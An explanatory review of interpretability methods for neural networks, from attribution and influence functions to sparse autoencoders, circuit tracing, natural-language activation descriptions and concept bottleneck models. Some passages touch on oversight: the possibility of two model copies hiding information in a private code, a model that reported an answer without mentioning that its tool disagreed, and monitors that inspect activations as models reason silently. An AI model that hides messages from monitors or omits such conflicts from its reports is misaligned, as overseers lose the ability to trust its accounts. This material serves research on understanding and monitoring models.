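The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose two lending models score an applicant by income alone, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the applicant's income. Income gets a credit of 1 in both models, because the credit has to equal the change in score from the baseline. But a little more income would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. The simpler method gets this right, since the gradient at the applicant's income is 1 in model A and −2 in model B.

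Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen at any input, as long as the model could be any of a wide range of functions, which neural networks can represent. If a rule uses only the credit to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way, its guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than flipping a coin. Ordinary networks might have been easier to explain than this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They asked whether the output would rise if a feature increased and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

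SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and the modeller wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% could shift the output by at least 1%. Five runs at random values within that range would detect the effect with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵, or 92%. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, reaching the same probability takes about 20,000 runs. The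 number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the modeller needs some idea of what to test.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions on 30 sales series by masking the inputs with the most credit first. The forecasts changed much faster than when the researchers masked inputs in random order (p < 0.001), though beating a random order is a modest standard. The result doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who asked about small changes near the actual input. Masking removes an input altogether, which is closer to what a comparison with a baseline measures.

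How much each input contributes to a prediction can also change when developers retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model with two closely related inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. Training can produce models that rely mainly on either one and predict about equally well, so a ranking of the inputs that never changes must be wrong for some of these models. Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can rank every input, describe each model accurately and stay the same after retraining. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had this kind of instability.

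Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, with interchangeable inputs tied, while the modeller with the knee X-ray wants to know what one particular network relied on.

### Testing the explanations on broken models

Researchers have no correct attribution to compare with, so they test attribution methods on networks with known defects. In the 2018 study that shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues also replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working back. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when those weights are randomized.

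Maps of the plain gradient changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly did. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained network. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, which puts the shape of the image into the map, so a person could easily mistake the map of a broken network for a sensible explanation.

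Later work has questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If each image contains two objects and only one determines the label, the trained network's map should highlight that object, but there is no reason to expect the same of a random network's map. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common measure of similarity between maps, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives when the upper layers are random.

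Researchers still use the test, and some methods fail it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image classifier barely changed the pixel rankings from a new method, SplitLRP (correlation about 1.00). *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, the learned weather model, for forecasts of humidity over the Alps and the tropical Pacific, and of temperature over the North Atlantic. The maps faded as the researchers randomised more of the network, and collapsed completely when the randomisation reached the layers that first read the input. This shows that the maps depend on what Aurora learned, but *GeoXplain* notes that it does not show they are scientifically valid.

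A more practical test is whether attribution helps people find real kinds of fault. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four faults in image classifiers and compared the resulting attribution maps. They also showed 54 people the predictions and maps from faulty dog-breed classifiers and asked them to say, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether they would recommend selling the classifiers.

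| Planted fault | What the maps showed | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Birds always against sky, dogs always against bamboo | They highlighted the background | Unsure, with median ratings of 2 to 3 |
| 10% of training labels swapped | They looked much the same whether an image had the right or wrong label | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
| Upper layers reset to random weights | Several methods, including guided backpropagation, showed almost no change | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
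| Images of a kind absent from training | They often looked similar to those from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

So the misleading background was the only fault that the maps clearly showed, and it was the one participants were least sure about. They rejected the other faulty models because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that spotting wrong predictions this way might not work for a task in which participants had no expertise.

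The participants who saw highlighted backgrounds could recognise them as irrelevant, but a modeller investigating the knee network may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to images of other classes and checking that the prediction changed more than 85% of the time.

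When the researchers knew about the tag and included it in the image, the maps highlighted it, but so did the maps of networks that ignored the tag. The researchers scored how closely each gradient map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For networks estimating age from hand X-rays, the average score was 0.65 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that did not. For dog breeds, the averages were 0.71 and 0.76, so the tag stood out slightly more in the maps of the network that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

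In a separate experiment with 200 people, participants who weren't told about possible cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw only its predictions. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median fell to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among those who were told, only the group using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which scores explanations differently, replies that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

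A highlighted tag on the knee X-ray is therefore a reason to investigate further. The modeller can cover the tag and run the network again, or add it to X-rays of healthy knees, and see whether the predictions change. Both methods test directly whether the network relies on the tag. However, a map that highlights nothing odd gives little reassurance.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

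The remaining approach is to ask which training examples caused the prediction. The obvious test is to remove an example, train the network again and see what changes, but a data set of 100,000 X-rays would require 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

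I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the prediction in question, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Together, H⁻¹ and ∇L(z) estimate how the parameters would shift if the model were trained without z, and ∇L(z′) converts that shift into a change in the loss on z′.

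The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to five measurements of a beam's sag: 27, 28, 28, 29 and 38 mm. If the loss for each measurement is half the squared error, the best value of θ is the average, 30 mm. The 38 looks like a typing error for 28. Its gradient is 30 − 38 = −8. Dividing this by the curvature, which is 1, and by the number of measurements, 5, gives a predicted change in θ of −1.6 mm from removing the 38. The true change is −2 mm, since the other four measurements average 28. The estimate is too small because the removed measurement is a fifth of the data. With a thousand measurements, it would be much closer.

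The formula is harder to apply to a neural network. The SAFARI-1 reactor network has about 239,000 parameters, so H would have about 57 billion entries, and researchers use approximations instead. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training before that point, when the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions.

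Early results with influence functions were mixed. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes how Koh and Liang swapped 10% of the labels in a training set and used influence functions to help find them, which saliency maps could not do in the planted-fault experiment. But Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate only for shallow networks and often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of this fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates.

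Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples with the most influence are relevant. They trained one language model on a collection of text and another on the same collection with every sentence that had a certain property removed, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. A good method should trace these answers back to the removed sentences. For each answer, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

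| What the model had learned | Highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to the right person | 30% |
| Facts, such as which city is a country's capital | 35% |

Which of the three approximations worked best varied. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. An ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", but did worse than the best influence method on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each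 only once.

Influence also depends on the random choices made in training. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions and two related methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training examples changed. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict the range of models that training could produce, since removing an example can change how widely the outputs vary without changing their average.

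*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the randomness by fixing the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the trained network depends only on the data. The method gives every training example a weight of 1 and works back through every step of training to calculate how the final output would change if each example's weight changed slightly. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly retrained a small image classifier, each time leaving out a random 1% of its training images. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many predictions at once.

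This method comes closer than any other here to tracing an error back through the steps that produced it, but it can fail over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity the method carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth removed the overflow, but the correlation with actual retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

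Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new scores for the same blocks of text were almost unrelated to the old ones (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). The knee modeller could therefore learn which X-rays affected this copy of the network, remove them, retrain with a new seed and find that other X-rays now mattered most.

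Patterns across categories of text were more stable. Worked examples of arithmetic were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, so the drop may be partly due to unfamiliar formatting rather than missing arithmetic.

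## Reading intermediate results out of a trained network

Attribution can show a modeller which inputs or training examples a prediction depended on, but not what the network calculated in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those intermediate results by translating activations into quantities that people recognise. To rely on such a translation, an auditor needs evidence that the quantity is decodable, meaning that someone can work it out from the latent state. The auditor also needs evidence that the network uses the quantity, so that changing it inside the network would change the output accordingly.

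### Reading a quantity and changing it

Network B, the two-node beam network, shows how these claims differ. For a floor load of 6 kN/m and a crowd load of 4 kN/m, its activations are 18 and 2. A researcher who didn't know the formulas could run the network on a few hundred beams with known loads and fit a simple rule, called a probe, that estimates the crowd load from the activations. A linear probe has the form

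estimate = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c,

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations and the researcher fits v₁, v₂ and c. Here the fit would give ¼, −¼ and 0, so the estimate is (18 − 2)/4 = 4. The crowd load is decodable.

But the same method would also find the reaction at the left support, even though network B has no step that calculates it. Statics gives this reaction as 3a + 0.75b, where a is the floor load and b is the crowd load, or 21 kN for this beam. A linear probe trained on correct reactions would return exactly 21 kN because it would have learned the formula from its own training examples. It would do so even if the weights leading to the network's output were wrong, so a correct reaction is no evidence that the sag is right.

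One safeguard is to fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, training did not make the information recoverable. The beam probe would fail this test, because two loads can be recovered from almost any two mixtures of them.

To find out whether the network uses the crowd load, the researcher has to change it inside the network and run the rest of the calculation. Raising it from 4 to 8 while keeping the floor load the same means changing the activations from 18 and 2 to 30 and −2. The output becomes 1.05 × 30 − 1.75 × 2 = 28 mm, which is the correct sag for the heavier crowd. If the network had a third node that held a copy of the crowd load, with a weight of zero on its connection to the output, a probe could read 4 from that node just as easily, but changing that copy to 8 would leave the output at 22.4 mm.

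These experiments are called interventions, and they are harder to interpret in a large network. The edited latent state may be one that no real input would produce. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair, so a small effect doesn't prove that a component was unused.

### Weather maps from inside a forecast

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues converted the latent states that GraphCast computes between one six-hourly weather map and the next into weather maps. They did the same for the latent states of Aurora and ArchesWeather.

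GraphCast has 16 processor blocks, Aurora 48 and ArchesWeather 32, and each block adds a correction to the latent state it receives. The easiest way to look for an intermediate forecast is to skip the remaining blocks and send the current state straight to the decoder. Researchers first tried this method, called the logit lens, on language models, where the decoder predicts the next word. In the weather models, it produced maps with impossibly large values and patterns left by the models' internal grids.

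The decoder learned to read only final states, and an intermediate state can hold the same information in different coordinates, as networks A and B do. So Beylich and colleagues fitted a translator for each depth, following a method for language models called the tuned lens:

X_F = WᵢXᵢ + bᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the latent state after i blocks, and X_F is an estimate of the final latent state. The matrix Wᵢ changes the coordinates and bᵢ adds a constant shift. Both are the same everywhere on the globe. In the beam example, a matrix with rows (¼, ¾) and (¼, −¼) would turn network B's activations of 18 and 2 into network A's 6 and 4.

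To train the translators, the researchers ran each model on weather from 2020 and adjusted Wᵢ and bᵢ to minimise the mean squared error between the translated state and the state after the model's last block. They held back a fifth of the cases to check the fit. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution partway through, so some of their states needed two or three translators in a row.

The decoded maps improved with almost every block. Early blocks made broad corrections and later ones filled in detail. In one forecast for Europe and the North Atlantic, GraphCast's first blocks changed the 500 hPa geopotential by up to about 300 m²/s², or 31 m of height, and the late blocks by about 40 m²/s², or 4 m. Over 48 forecasts, the typical width of GraphCast's corrections to this field shrank from roughly 1,500 km to 280 km. The other two models' corrections also went from coarse to fine, but with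 jumps where the resolution changed. Large weather systems were close to geostrophic balance from the start, while smaller ones moved towards it over successive blocks.

Much of the forecast was already present in the encoder's output, before the first block. Beylich and colleagues decoded that output and measured the correlation between the change in the weather it implied and the change in the full model's forecast. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns matched exactly.

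| Correlation with the full model's predicted change | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 2 m above the ground | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

This is surprising because the points of the internal grid have not yet exchanged any information. But each point has data from two successive times, some detail about its immediate surroundings, its position, and the time of day. That seems to be enough to move a large wave further along its path. GraphCast also receives the incoming sunlight, which may be why it did so well on temperature.

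Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting. But they trained the translator to predict the final state, and for GraphCast, which has 512 activations at each grid point, one translator has more than 262,000 adjustable numbers. The translator could therefore have learned some of the forecasting itself, just as the beam probe learned statics. The correlation of 0.82 shows that the first latent state contains enough information for a linear translator and the decoder to produce most of the pattern, but it doesn't show how much of that pattern GraphCast had already computed.

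The decoded maps are easy to interpret because they are in ordinary units such as metres and kelvins, but there are no separate correct values to check them against. Three hours into a six-hour forecast, a physics-based model describes the atmosphere at hour three, and a forecaster can compare that with observations from the same time. GraphCast's map after eight of its 16 blocks is a rough version of the six-hour forecast, not a description of the weather at hour three. The forecaster can compare it only with observations from hour six, which would also test the final forecast. A large error after eight blocks isn't a fault if the other eight remove it.

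Beylich and colleagues also did not change a decoded quantity inside a model to see whether the later blocks responded. They point out that the method doesn't directly connect the changing state to the model's learned parameters. The maps might still help modellers trace an error to one part of the network. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, for example, a modeller could look for the block where the wrong position first appears.

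### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only quantities that the researcher already has in mind. Sparse autoencoders instead search the latent states for recurring patterns, and people try to work out what each pattern means afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a latent state, x, as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

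Each d is a direction, or fixed pattern of activations, and each z is the strength of that pattern in the current state. Researchers call the patterns features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where x̂ is the reconstructed state. The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Some designs cap the number of active features instead.

The list is usually much longer than the number of activations, because many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have nodes, an idea called superposition. Suppose two activations carry three kinds of load, with floor load along (1, 0), crowd load along (0, 1) and snow load along (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3 and 4 could then mean a floor load of 3 and a crowd load of 4, or a snow load of 5 alone. The autoencoder would output the snow reading, because the penalty is proportional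 to the sum of the loads, which is 5 for snow and 7 for floor and crowd together. That is a good guess only if different loads rarely occur together.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the latent states in the middle of GraphCast, using 40 years of weather. One autoencoder had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any grid point. Feature 3243 was active mainly in tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means flagging every cyclone location and nothing else, while the best single activation scored 0.01.

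Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. This is weaker evidence, because anything with a yearly cycle will look somewhat like sea ice, and MacMillan and Ouellette claim only a correlation. Some features followed the layout of GraphCast's internal grid and often had nothing to do with the weather.

The same analysis of a copy of GraphCast with random weights also found features that rose and fell with the time of day and the season, so those cycles in the trained model could reflect the data rather than anything it learned. But the random copy's most active features mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained model's looked much more like weather patterns.

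MacMillan and Ouellette then tested whether GraphCast used the cyclone feature. They ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021 and multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. Larger factors produced stronger storms. The largest increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm, but in the other runs Ida kept roughly its normal path and died out over land. With moderate changes, the winds around the eye also stayed consistent with the pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether this reflects an internal concept of a cyclone or GraphCast's ability to repair a disturbed state.

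So the cyclone feature has an approximate meaning and a demonstrated role in the forecast. Physics gives no expected value for its strength, but a modeller could make it a rough gauge by calibrating it against the wind speeds of past storms. But its score of 0.48 means it must miss many cyclone locations, raise many false alarms, or both.

### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing looks for chains of features that lead to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used it on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of other features and the chance of each possible next word. The result is an attribution graph, which also contains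 error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. They grouped related features by hand, then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

In their best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered Austin. The graph had a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed these and switched on the corresponding California features, the model answered Sacramento.

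"Texas" is close to being an intermediate quantity in the engineer's sense. It has a clear meaning, anyone can check it in an atlas, and the swap shows that it affects the answer. Suppose the model had wrongly answered Sacramento to the original question. If the active features stood for California, the model probably misidentified the state; if they stood for Texas, the mistake was more likely in the step from state to capital. An engineer locates an error in the beam calculation in the same way. However, the graph also had a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model could sometimes get the right capital without the right state.

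Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so an auditor can't assume that the model would use the same steps to answer a question about Chicago.

The names people give to features can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that appeared to mean "green". Both were usually active on text about green things, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

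The feature that was idle in the question about grass concerned the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that affected the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding each feature's effect on the output words and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. These small, preliminary tests suggest that the usual way of labelling a feature, from the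 texts that activate it most, is a poor guide to its effect on a particular answer.

### Testing the tools on known answers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial latent states from features they had chosen themselves. Each state had 100 activations and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four leading autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

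| Design | True features recovered when all were equally common | True features recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK may have done better because it strictly limits the number of active features in every example, while the other designs have more freedom. In the more realistic test, with some features much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but the features they recovered were almost all among the most common. A good reconstruction was therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the right features. Missing the rare features is a problem for an auditor, because a fault may depend on one of them.

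The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They had no list of true features to compare with, so they used the field's standard measures and tried to match the trained autoencoders' scores with autoencoders that had learned less. In one version, training could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point.

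| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines were less random than they sound. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37°. A direction that turns that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's latent states, which have 2,304 activations, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a baseline direction can still learn a great deal.

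When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoders reproduced only 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts. But they detected concepts about as well as fully trained ones. With 73,728 features, a few will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

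Later work supports that reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored an existing autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the random seed. For the single-feature concept test, two scores had to differ by more than 0.035 to be reliably different, so the gap of 0.03 in the table could be noise. For the written descriptions, the threshold was 0.016, so that gap is more likely to be real. Chanin also found that one popular measure, not among the four in the table, gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The most reliable measure tested concepts from 113 data sets instead of five, but it still had trouble telling similar autoencoders apart.

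Scores for individual features can also be unreliable, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to examine particular ones. In the usual scoring method, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that details of this procedure, such as the source of the text and the random choice of examples, together affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. On three of the four measures tested, the ten highest-scoring features from one random sample hardly overlapped with the ten from another, even though the average score was stable.

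In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need autoencoders to read intermediate results. According to Cammarata, single neurons (nodes) seemed unreadable because people had studied badly designed networks with poor tools. A 2023 OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata treats a neuron's high and low values separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

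If Cammarata is right, at least some activations in modern language models have individual meaning, but engineers would still not know what values to expect.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools describe a network's activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. The tool may be less reliable on activations unlike those in the examples.

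*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study and needs no known answers. One copy turns an activation vector, the list of activations at one layer for one word or part of a word, into a few paragraphs of text. The other is trained to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the company uses this indirect score because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so descriptions can't be marked right or wrong.

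They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error)/(variance of the activations),

which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A possible loophole is that the two copies could develop a private code, with text that looks like English but carries hidden information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

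A description can yield a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors often, and further training didn't make them much rarer. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

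These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the input with the input itself. A claim about what the model is calculating can't be checked this way, so the researchers looked for other evidence. In one test, the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it had already chosen the word "rabbit". The researchers changed references to rabbits in the description to references to mice, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's latent state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, which shows that the description captured, though imperfectly, something the model used.

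The descriptions have also helped trace errors to their sources. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They confirmed the suspicion by searching the training data and finding such examples.

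In another case, the researchers gave the same model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. An auditor can confirm this intermediate result with a calculator and see why the model ignored the tool.

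Other researchers are improving the simpler lenses. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a latent state by estimating how small changes to that state would affect later parts of the calculation, on average across many positions in many texts. Some positions give such noisy estimates that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

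Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they work together. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations into the causes of unwanted behaviour.

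Reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

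## Models built to expose intermediate quantities

Developers can choose meaningful quantities in advance and design the model so that its answer depends on them, rather than searching for such quantities in a trained network. Some designs use concepts that a specialist would recognise, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray. Others keep the physical equations of a traditional simulation and use a network only for the parts that nobody can calculate well.

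### Predicting concepts before the answer

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and gives a score for each concept on a short list. The second, f, calculates the answer from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

The idea is older than modern neural networks, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave a simple way to apply it to almost any of them. The developer gives one layer as many nodes as there are concepts, and adds a term to the loss that compares each node's activation with a label for its concept. Each of those activations then has a name and a correct value, but someone has to label the concepts in the training examples.

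There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and never sees g's predictions. In sequential training, the developer trains g first and then trains f on its predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

loss = (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts),

which lets the concepts themselves shift if that improves the answer. The smaller λ is, the more they can shift.

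Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For the knees, radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it had to pick one of 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings were black.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
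|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on the bird task. Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the bird task, although the simulation assumed that the person always identifies features such as wing colour correctly.

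One joint model, however, with a λ of only 0.01, gave slightly worse answers when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. Its second stage had evidently learned to use those ten numbers as something other than the radiologists' grades.

When the concepts do keep their meaning, a specialist can use the ten scores to look for the error in the earlier example, where a network classified a healthy knee as arthritic. If the scores indicate a bone spur that isn't there, the error is in the first stage, and the specialist can correct the score and see whether the diagnosis changes. If all ten scores are right, the error is in the second stage or the list of concepts leaves out something important. But the first stage is still an ordinary neural network, so the specialist can't trace the false bone spur any further back.

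### When a score means more than its label

A concept score can carry information beyond what its label describes, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model can predict this from the biopsy image, training rewards it for encoding the prediction in the scores for the listed concepts.

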